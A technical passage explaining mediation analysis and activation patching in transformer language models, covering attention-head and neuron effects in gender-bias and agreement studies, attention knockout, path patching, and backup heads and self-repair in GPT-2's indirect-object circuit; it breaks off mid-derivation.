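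Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of the heads' individual indirect effects with the joint effect of all heads. The difference was between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model, so they concluded that heads work largely independently. That is plausible for these models, but the difference could also be small because positive and negative interactions between heads cancel out.

### Are neurons synergistic?

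For neurons in GPT-2 small, by contrast, the individual indirect effects added up to 4.0, while swapping all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons combine synergistically, amplifying one another's effects.

A simple calculation, not in their paper, suggests another explanation. Suppose each of 100 neurons raises the ratio by 5%, whatever the others do. The individual effects add up to 100 × 0.05 = 5, but the joint effect is 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 130. On a log scale, each neuron adds about 0.049 and all of them together add 4.9, so there is no synergy.

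How much of the gap could this explain? If the individual effects add up to $S$ and multiply independently, the joint effect can't exceed $e^S - 1$, because $1 + z \le e^z$ for any number $z$. The last row of this table, also not from the paper, gives that limit:

| | DistilGPT-2 | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of individual effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Joint effect | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |
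| Highest joint effect from multiplication alone | 897 | 54 | 32 | 7 | 17 |

Multiplication could account for the whole gap in DistilGPT-2, about half of the joint effect in GPT-2 small, and much less in the larger models. But the limit assumes each neuron has the same effect on every prompt. If the individual effects added up to 8 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, the average sum would still be 4, while multiplication could give an average joint effect of almost 1,500. The published averages therefore aren't enough to distinguish synergy from multiplication.

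Measuring the effects on the logarithm of the ratio, one prompt at a time, could show whether the neurons act independently or amplify one another. For the nurse prompt, the joint effect on this scale is 4.55. If the individual effects add up to about 4.55, the neurons act independently, and if the sum is much smaller, they amplify one another. The appendix of the 2020 paper repeats several analyses with other outcome measures but does not report this comparison.

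The test should also use one layer at a time. The neurons in the study include the 768 entries of the profession word's embedding, which is the only part of the input that the edit changes. Swapping these alone turns the "nurse" run into the "man" run, so it produces the total effect by definition. Because the embedding makes up less than 8% of the neurons, the paper's finding that 4% of neurons match the total effect is less striking. Neurons at the same index in neighbouring layers also often had similar effects, probably because the residual stream carries the same values forward, so a sum over all layers may count some contributions more than once.

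Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, provide further evidence from the same profession prompts. They searched for the sets of feed-forward neurons with the largest joint effect. In GPT-2 small, sets of up to 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 15% of neurons had effects of 48, 146, 1,320 and 8,655. The logarithm of the ratio rises by about 1 for every additional 2.5% of neurons, as expected if the effects multiply.

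But the 15% of neurons with the largest individual effects had a joint effect of only 141. If the effects multiplied independently and were the same on every prompt, no other 15% would have had a larger joint effect. So either the neurons interact even on a log scale, or their effects differ a lot between prompts, or both.

### Subject–verb agreement

The closest successor to the 2020 study is *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), in which Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues studied how models predict the right verb form, such as "confuses" rather than "confuse" after "The athlete". Their edit switched the subject between singular and plural. The outcome was the probability of the verb form that was wrong before the edit, divided by the probability of the form that was right. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, some of which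 put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The mother behind the cars approves".

The models' total effects ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. Each total effect combines a model's preferences on both versions of the prompt. Suppose the right verb form is 40 times as likely as the wrong one after a singular subject, and 50 times as likely after a plural one. Changing the subject from singular to plural then moves the ratio of the plural form's probability to the singular form's from 1/40 to 50, and the total effect is 50 × 40 − 1 = 1,999. Unlike in the gender study, larger models did not consistently have larger effects.

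In GPT-2 small, most attention heads with large effects, positive or negative, were in the upper-middle layers, but the effects showed no consistent trend across sentence structures. For most structures the effects added up to roughly zero, and Finlayson and colleagues wrote that they "may simply be noise".

Heads must still play a part in agreement. In "The mother behind the cars", the model predicts the verb at "cars", and only attention heads can carry the subject's number there. The result probably reflects the choice of mediator, because Finlayson and colleagues followed the 2020 method, which swaps attention weights. If a head always attends to the second word, its weights are the same for "mother" and "mothers", so swapping them has no effect. The head still passes on different information, because the vectors at that position differ. In the pronoun sentences, by contrast, the edited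 word came last, so the vectors before it stayed the same.

Setting heads to zero gave steadier results. One head in the lowest layer mattered for every structure, and it always attended to the second word of the prompt. The paper calls the effect of zeroing a head Pearl's "controlled indirect effect", but Pearl's framework has no such effect. Zeroing a head is an ablation, so it does not show that the head carries the subject's number.

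Finlayson and colleagues had clearer results for neurons. The effects grew towards the last layers when the verb directly followed the subject, but when other words came between them, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell to zero. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. But if they swapped neurons at the subject, as the 2020 study did at the profession word, part of this contrast follows from the architecture, because after the last attention layer nothing at the subject's position can affect a prediction made at a later word.

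### Later studies of the same prompts

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, repeated the head analysis in GPT-2 small with the profession templates instead of pronoun sentences. Their ten strongest heads were mostly in the final layers rather than the middle ones. They suggest the choice of dataset explains the difference. However, the mediators also differed, because they swapped the heads' outputs at the last word, while the earlier study swapped attention weights.

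Both results can be right, since the different layers may reflect different tasks. In the profession templates, heads must carry the noun's gender to the end of the prompt, whereas in the pronoun sentences they must link the pronoun to one of two people. Neither set of heads can be called "the" gender-bias heads of GPT-2.

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces activations to diagnose gender bias in three families of models that process both images and text, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. By its own account, the paper uses causal notation but measures controlled interventions rather than natural mediation, so its numbers aren't comparable with those from 2020.

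Yan and colleagues also re-ran the attention experiments on all 160 Winobias prompts in GPT-2 and two newer small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. In every model, about half of the components raised the effect and half lowered it, which fits the earlier finding that many heads reduce the total effect. They report an effect of 0.105 for the best single head in GPT-2 small, against 0.111 for the 14 heads chosen greedily. This small difference is hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, which needed ten heads, although that study used filtered prompts.

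Their results also test whether head effects add up. If they did, choosing the heads with the largest individual effects would always give the best set. The table compares this choice with the best set that Yan and colleagues found by any method when swapping 10% of heads:

| Model | Heads with the largest individual effects | Best set found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.108 | 0.111 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.374 | 0.391 |
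| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.752 |

The two choices were almost equally good in GPT-2 and Qwen, as expected if the effects roughly add up. In Llama, the heads with the largest individual effects did worse than the best of 1,000 random sets, which reached 0.322. Vig and colleagues' finding that heads act nearly independently therefore does not hold for all transformers and has to be checked for each model.

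## Which part of an attention head should be the mediator?

Before 2020, researchers mostly looked at attention weights alone and argued about whether they explain a prediction. Vig and colleagues swapped the weights because the edited pronoun came last in their sentences. Most later studies swap a head's whole output, which also includes the information the head moves. The two choices can give very different answers, even for the same head and prompts.

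### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the network makes its prediction from that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

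Jain and Wallace found neither pattern consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the prediction's sensitivity to that word averaged about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The average was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately. They then shuffled the weights of each text 100 times without changing the word vectors, and the prediction often barely changed. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as when the network predicted that a patient had diabetes. This is probably because a few telling words decide the diabetes cases.

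Very different weights can give the same average. If three words have the values 1, 0 and −1, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give 0. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search had too much freedom. For an average film review, it could adjust about 179 weights to reproduce a single number, and it could do so separately for each review. They also pointed out that the parameters that compute the weights are trained together with the rest of the network, so perhaps no trained network would ever produce the replacement weights.

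Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained networks with equal attention weights for all words. On one news dataset, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so learning the weights made little difference there. On the diabetes data, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the recurrent network's weights for the diabetes data to a simple model that processes each word separately. This model scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights, so the recurrent network's weights contained useful information about which words matter.

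They also trained complete networks to copy the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for each review separately. On the diabetes data, such weights helped the simple model much less, and it scored 0.503.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible to people or faithful to what the network does. They considered it largely unanswered whether high weights on certain words lead a model to its prediction. Kadem and Zheng credit them with arguing that answering this requires causal intervention, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's own tests all involved training new models. The dispute continued over transformers, with Naim and Asher (2024) arguing in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that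 the formal arguments against attention weights are incorrect and that part of the attention matrix does have a causal role in the output.

Shuffling the attention weights is also an intervention, but the shuffled weights do not come from any input. Mediation analysis takes the replacement weights from a second prompt, so it measures how much of the effect of changing the prompt passes through the attention weights.

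### What each patch replaces

A researcher can replace several parts of a head's computation, $o_i = \big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, r_j W_V\big) W_O$, with their values from another run:

| Mediator | Copied from the other run | Left as it is in the current run |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | $a_{ij}$ | The value vectors |
| Value vectors | $r_j W_V$ | The attention weights |
| Head output | $o_i$, and so weights and values together | The other heads in the layer |
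| Query, key or value input | The residual stream as one of the three matrices receives it | The other two inputs |
| Connection between two tokens | The key and value of position $j$, for use by position $i$ only | Everything else that position $i$ receives |
| Connection from a head to a later component | The head's output, for use by that component only | What all other components receive from the head |

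The researcher also chooses which positions to patch. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* describes patching a head's output only at the last token of a number sequence. This leaves out any effect the head has by changing earlier positions that later heads use.

Descriptions of activation patching don't always make clear whether later components recompute after the patch, as they normally do. *HydraHead* (2026) describes it as replacing one head's output "while all other components remain at their clean values", and says this measures the head's direct effect. If later components kept their clean values, the patch would measure only what the head adds directly to the logits. If they recompute, it measures the effect along every path from the head onward.

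### A head with two tokens

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, each with a single number as its value. On the clean prompt, the weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the values (1, −1), so the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. On the corrupted prompt, the weights are (0.3, 0.7) and the values (2, −1), which gives 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. There are four combinations:

| | Corrupted values (2, −1) | Clean values (1, −1) |
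|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weights (0.3, 0.7) | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Clean weights (0.8, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Patching the whole output into the corrupted run raises it by 0.7. Patching only the weights raises it by 1.5, and patching only the values lowers it by 0.3. With stars for the corrupted run, the change in the output is

$$o - o^* = \underbrace{\sum_j (a_j - a_j^*)\,v_j^*}_{1.5} + \underbrace{\sum_j a_j^*\,(v_j - v_j^*)}_{-0.3} + \underbrace{\sum_j (a_j - a_j^*)(v_j - v_j^*)}_{-0.5}.$$

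The last term is the interaction. On the clean prompt, the first token has more weight but a smaller value, so the extra weight adds less than it would with the corrupted values.

The head's effect (0.7) and the attention pattern's effect (1.5) are therefore different quantities. The pattern's explained share of the head's effect is 214%. Its owed share is 143%, because putting the corrupted weights into the clean run lowers the output by 1.0. For the values, the two shares are −43% and −114%. All four percentages are correct, but readers can't tell from "this head mediates the effect" which one a paper measured. In a real network, these are effects only on the head's output, and later nonlinear components can add further interactions.

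The weights always sum to one, so one can increase only if others decrease. In the example, 0.5 of the weight moves from the second token to the first, and the effect is 0.5 × (2 − (−1)) = 1.5. The effect depends on the two values only through their difference, so if both tokens had the same value, changing the weights would not affect the output.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores attention heads by how far the vectors they write point towards the answer. Its appendix proves that this score reduces to one based on attention weights if every position would supply the same vector. Each token's contribution is then exactly proportional to its weight, but changing the attention pattern would have no effect.

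### Patterns and values in current models

Some recent experiments patch the two parts separately. Li and colleagues studied how Pythia-410M responds to counts of symbols, and compared patching only the attention pattern with patching only what the same heads write. In one type of prompt, patching the pattern gave a match of 0.35 with the target effect, and patching what the heads write gave 0.88. The second patch also worked better in examples from two other types of prompt, while both had substantial effects in a fourth. Li and colleagues warn that the two figures are not additive shares of the complete effect, as one would expect if the pattern and the values interact.

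In other cases the attention pattern is the natural mediator. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied Molmo-7B, a model that counts the objects in an image by writing each one's coordinates in turn. They replaced the attention map from when the model wrote one object's coordinates with the map from when it wrote another's. This made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in layer 19, where they traced it to a few heads. Layer 19 was also where the centre of the model's attention was closest to the coordinates it wrote.

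Haputhanthri and colleagues used the patch to study how the model keeps count. When they patched in the attention map of a later object, the model continued from that object and skipped the ones in between. When they patched in the map of an earlier object, the model did not go back and recount from there, so it must keep some record of what it has already counted. Patching the maps suits this task for the same reason it suits the pronoun sentences. The image comes before the generated text, so the keys and values at its positions stay fixed while the model writes, and mainly the attention weights on them change.

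Large changes to the pattern can also have little effect. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports an experiment that moved attention from certain high-attention tokens to the rest of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the attention on the relevant object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed flat and the outputs changed only slightly.

Concentrated attention isn't good evidence that a head is important. In TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, but *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found a large ablation effect for only one of them.

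### Queries and keys

The attention weights depend on both queries and keys, because each score is the product of a query and a key. Suppose the last position's query and the first token's key are both 0 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, while the second token's key is always 0. In the corrupted run, both scores are 0, so each token gets a weight of 0.5. Patching in only the clean query or only the clean key leaves both scores at 0, but patching in both raises the first token's score to 4 and its weight to 0.98.

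This is a logical AND inside a single head, so a researcher who patches queries and keys separately to find where the information comes from should also patch them together.

### Attention knockout

Sometimes the question is not which head matters but whether information passes directly from one word to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced a method for this called attention knockout. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", choosing only those that each model completed correctly, here with "Apple". The method has four steps:

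1. Run the sentence normally and record the probability of the answer.
2. Choose a connection, such as the one that lets the last position attend to the words "Beats Music", and a range of neighbouring layers.
3. Run the sentence again. In every head of those layers, replace the scores for that connection with minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the last position gives those words no weight.
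4. Let the rest of the network recompute, and measure how far the probability falls.

Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position first receives information about the relation (ownership) and then extracts the answer from the subject.

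The last position could still get information about the subject in unblocked layers, or from other words that have already attended to it. To reduce the first problem, Geva and colleagues blocked the direct connection in nine of GPT-2's 48 layers at a time, and in five of GPT-J's 28. A large drop shows that the connection matters in those layers, but a small drop doesn't show that the information is absent or unused.

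Knockout is an ablation, so the 60% is not a fraction mediated. To measure what fraction of the effect of changing the company passes along the connection, a researcher would run the sentence with another company as the subject, then let the last position use the keys and values of that company's name while all other positions kept those of "Beats Music".

Knockout also changes the weights of all other tokens, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to 1. In the clean run of the two-token head, blocking the second token raises the first token's weight from 0.8 to 1 and the output from 0.6 to 1.0. Setting the second token's value to zero instead leaves the first token's weight at 0.8, so the output is 0.8. Although the outputs differ, both methods stop the second token's information, and Geva and colleagues describe their blocking effect as effectively the same.

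The difference can be written down for any head. Let $M$ be the total weight of the tokens that remain, $\mu_S$ the weighted average of their values and $\mu_T$ that of the removed ones. The head's output changes by

$$\text{without rescaling: } -(1-M)\,\mu_T, \qquad \text{with rescaling: } (1-M)(\mu_S - \mu_T).$$

Rescaling causes less disturbance when the removed tokens have values similar to the others, and more when they have opposite values, as in the example. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) found that rescaling the remaining weights can substantially reduce the number of tokens a model needs to keep its performance. A paper that removes connections should therefore report whether it rescaled the weights.

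Researchers still use knockout on current models. *Back to the Question* (2026) applied it to layers 9 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B while the model answered questions with five irrelevant images added to the input. The experiment counted the wrong answers that the knockout corrected and the right answers that it spoiled. Both counts are necessary because a knockout that changed answers at random would also correct some of them.

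The layers that contribute most to factual recall differ between models. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that early feed-forward layers contributed most to adding facts about the subject at its last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of whole attention and feed-forward layers and found that in Qwen models the early attention layers contribute more at that position.

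### Path patching

Patching a head's output affects every later component that uses it. Path patching instead changes what a single later component receives. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for pairs of attention heads. Suppose we want to know how much an early head affects the outcome through the query of a later head:

1. Run the reference prompt. Save the early head's output $h^*$ and the residual stream $r^*$ that enters the later head's layer.
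2. Run the changed prompt and save the early head's new output $h$.
3. Compute the later head's query from $r^* - h^* + h$. This is the residual stream as it would be if the early head's output had changed and everything else in it had stayed the same.
4. Run the reference prompt again with this query in the later head, leave its keys and values alone, and let all later components recompute.

The change in the outcome is the early head's effect on the output through the later head's query. Replacing the key or the value instead of the query in step 3 gives the effect through that input.

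Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They write the network as a formula and give each path its own copy of the input. Take a small network with two components, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

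The formula now has four copies of $x$, one for each path, and a researcher can change each one separately. For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = a^2$, and suppose the input changes from 1 to 2. The output rises from 12 to 42, a total effect of 30.

| Copy changed | Path | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | Through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ | 28 | 16 |
| $x_2$ | Through $f_1$ only | 19 | 7 |
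| $x_1$ | Through $f_0$ only | 14 | 2 |
| $x_0$ | Through neither | 13 | 1 |

Patching the output of $f_0$ in the usual way changes $x_3$ and $x_1$ together. This has an effect of 18, of which 16 passes through $f_1$. The four effects add up to 26, and the missing 4 is an interaction between the two paths that enter $f_1$.

Each of these is a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out. But they use it in an unusual way. A hypothesis names the paths that matter, and they send the changed input along all the *other* paths. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. They report

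$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the other paths change}}{\text{average change when everything changes}}.$$

The numerator is the size of the direct effect that avoids the named paths. Apart from its use of absolute changes, the "proportion explained" is therefore the owed share for the move from the original input to the changed one. It would be the explained share for the reverse move, because it also measures how much of the original output the named paths can restore by themselves. That is why Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call it a measure of sufficiency. Using absolute changes keeps effects in opposite directions on different inputs from cancelling.

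The method was tested on induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. For example, given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the simplest account, a head in an early layer records at "athan" that the previous token was "N". At the second "N", the query of a later head, called the induction head, matches the key at "athan", and the head's value input supplies "athan" as the prediction.

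Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested each part of this account in a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The hypothesis that the value input depends only on the token itself explained 64.1% of the effect, and the same hypothesis for the query explained 48.7%. The hypothesis that the key depends only on the early head explained 53.3%. With all three restrictions in place, the account explained only 28.2% of the effect.

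The size of each shortfall helped the researchers find what the hypothesis was missing. Several first-layer heads attend to their own position, which gives the same token a second route. Including these routes raised the figure to 86.2% for values and 72.6% for queries, but only to 55.8% for keys. The keys also used tokens further back, so the model was matching longer sequences. One induction head also tended to repeat earlier words regardless of what came before them. After the researchers added paths for both, the combined hypothesis explained 73.5%. Patching the induction heads' outputs would have shown that the heads mattered, but not which of their inputs the simple account described incorrectly.

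### Practical limits

Copying attention weights or value vectors requires prompts that line up token by token. A researcher can copy a head's output at the last position between prompts of different lengths, but the patch then also measures the effect of the difference in length.

Much of the attention in a transformer often goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had to reconstruct a whole passage from a single trained vector placed at the start of the text. This vector received 20% to 60% of the attention in certain middle layers. Blocking a token with 60% of the weight multiplies all the other weights by 2.5, so the result reflects both the loss of that token and the amplification of all the others.

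A high weight on a sink may also mean that the head has little to add, because attending to a sink whose value vector is close to zero keeps the head's output small. But a sink can hold information that many positions need. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) separates these cases with two interventions. One replaces the sink's value and keeps all the weights, and the other removes attention to the sink and keeps all the values. If the first has no effect and the second does, the head relies on the sink to absorb attention, but not on the information stored there.

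In many current models, heads share keys and values. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) describes two such designs: grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share them, and multi-query attention, in which all heads do. In a model with 32 heads and 8 sets of keys and values, changing one value vector affects four heads. Each head still has its own queries, attention weights and output. To change the values for only one head, a researcher has to patch that head's copy after the program has distributed the shared vectors to the group.

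## Why does a head's effect depend on the other heads?

Patching changes one head's output and lets that change affect the rest of the network. The size of the effect depends on what the other heads output, so the same head can have a large effect in one case and almost none in another. Researchers have studied this most closely in a small task where they also found the best-known circuit of attention heads.

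### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tests GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The outcome is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

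One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
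| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to that following word and signal the repetition too |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names as well, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Raise the right name's logit mainly when the name movers are out of action |

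For the second input, the researchers used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repetition and both original names.

The researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching. Only a few heads had a large effect through their direct path to the output. These included the three name movers, which gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When the researchers passed the vector of a name through a name mover's value and output matrices, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then patched the inputs to the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Patching the inputs to those heads' values led them to the duplicate token and induction heads. The S-inhibition heads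 pass on the name to avoid and, to a greater extent, its position in the sentence.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by knocking out the three they had found, all at once, replacing their outputs with averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with those heads still knocked out, found other heads that now affected the logits directly, and labelled the eight strongest as backups. In the intact network, four of these behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mostly to "John".

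A search that removes one head at a time can easily miss such heads. The usual test of a finished circuit can miss them too. It replaces every head outside the circuit with an average output and measures how much of the behaviour survives. The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, or 87% of its performance. A less complete circuit, without the backup and negative heads, did better on this test, coming within 0.1.

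Wang and colleagues therefore added a second test, completeness, which knocks out the same heads in the circuit and in the full network and compares the resulting logit differences. The smaller circuit fails when the name movers are knocked out, because the full network still has backup heads that the circuit lacks. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers knocked out random subsets or whole groups. But a greedy search for the worst subsets found some where the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference, so some of the heads that matter must lie outside even this circuit.

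### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 has backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages robustness. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Backups can therefore form without dropout, though it could still contribute to them in GPT-2.

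The Chinchilla study used 1,209 factual prompts to measure how much each layer's output adds directly to the logit of the predicted word, and how much that logit drops when the researchers replace the output with one from another prompt. The drop was usually smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large, because the replacement removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. After the replacement, a later attention layer contributed more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top word's logit, lowered it less. For replacements in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss.

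McGrath and colleagues describe both kinds of response with a toy model. The input $x$ moves from 0 to 1, the mediator is $m = x$, and the outcome is $m$ plus the response of a later component. In erasure, the later component always subtracts $m$. In self-repair, it adds nothing while $m = x$ but adds $x$ when $m$ and $x$ differ.

| | Nothing changed | Mediator only | Everything but the mediator | Everything | NIE | TIE |
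|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can distinguish erasure from self-repair by putting the new mediator value into the reference run, but not by putting the old value into the changed run, which has no effect in either case. Erasure also involves no interaction. If a later layer always removed 70% of what a head adds, both mediated effects would shrink to 30% of their former size and still agree. Compensation makes them disagree only when it depends on what the rest of the network receives, as in the second row, the OR from earlier.

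In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads, replacing their outputs, on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found repair for many later-layer heads across several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and it was sometimes so large that ablation improved the prediction.

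Part of this repair needs no other head. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no later components to respond, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

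where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. With a logit of 10, a lost contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale repairs 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair.

Something similar can happen inside a head when attention weight removed from one token shifts to others with similar values. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient for a token's attention score can then be close to zero even when the gradient for its attention weight is large. Methods that estimate importance from gradients can miss such tokens.

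Recent work has moved from studying repair after ablation to studying opposition between components that exists beforehand. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer on average partly reverses the one before it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, and adjusts the correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern, so it can't explain GPT-2's backup heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair in the indirect-object circuit is opposition between components that is already present in the undamaged model and is released by ablation.

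Both kinds of response seem to occur in Pythia-410M. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one after another, ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text. The backup response grew, while the suppression of copied words fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected later heads did not make the backup heads respond, so the signal that triggers them must arrive by other routes.

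### Restoring and corrupting the same head

If the three-name sentence is the reference input $x^*$ and the sentence with Mary and John is the changed input $x$, then restoring a head measures its NIE. Corrupting the head measures its TIE, which is the NIE plus the interaction.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of such sentences. With the paper's own labels translated, the averages for the circuit are:

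| Group | NIE (restoring) | TIE (corrupting) |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.82 to 2.58 | −0.47 to 0.38 |
| Backup name movers | −0.36 to 0.48 | −0.36 to 0.34 |
| Negative name movers | −1.61 and −0.85 | −1.25 and −0.83 |
| S-inhibition heads | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 1.21 |
| Duplicate token heads | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| Induction heads | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.08 |
| Previous token heads | −0.01 and 0.00 | 0.06 and 0.45 |

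The most extreme case is the name mover L9H9, head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero). Restoring it raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it lowers the difference by only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281.

We can also use the paper's figures to express both effects as shares of the total effect. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads at every position lowers the logit difference by 3.68. Both sentences end in the same word, and feed-forward layers work within one position, so this patch makes the last position identical to the reference run's, and the total effect is also 3.68. L9H9's explained share is 70% and its owed share is 8%, for the same head, sentences and outcome.

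The gap arises from what the head passes on. A name mover's output contains the name "Mary", so it raises the logit of "Mary" even in a sentence about Anna, Paul and Kate. Corrupting a name mover in the original sentence has less effect, because other heads also supply "Mary" and the negative heads lower the logit less when a name mover is missing. The pattern is reversed for heads earlier in the circuit. Their output indicates which name to avoid, which is useless in a sentence that doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring them there achieves almost nothing, while corrupting them in the original sentence misdirects the name movers.

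Each measure therefore misses part of the circuit. The four backups that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads by restoring, but between 15th and 128th by corrupting. Another name mover, L9H6, drops from 2nd to 142nd because corrupting it improves the prediction by 0.47. Someone who only corrupted heads would conclude that it is harmful. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by corrupting, but only one does by restoring.

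These are averages, and the effects vary a lot between individual sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the NIE across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Interaction as curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove what controls the size of the interaction. Let $z$ be the residual stream after the head has added its output, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the outcome that the rest of the network computes from it. Changing the input moves the head's output by $\delta_M$ and everything else in the stream by $\delta_B$. Starting from the reference value $z^*$, define

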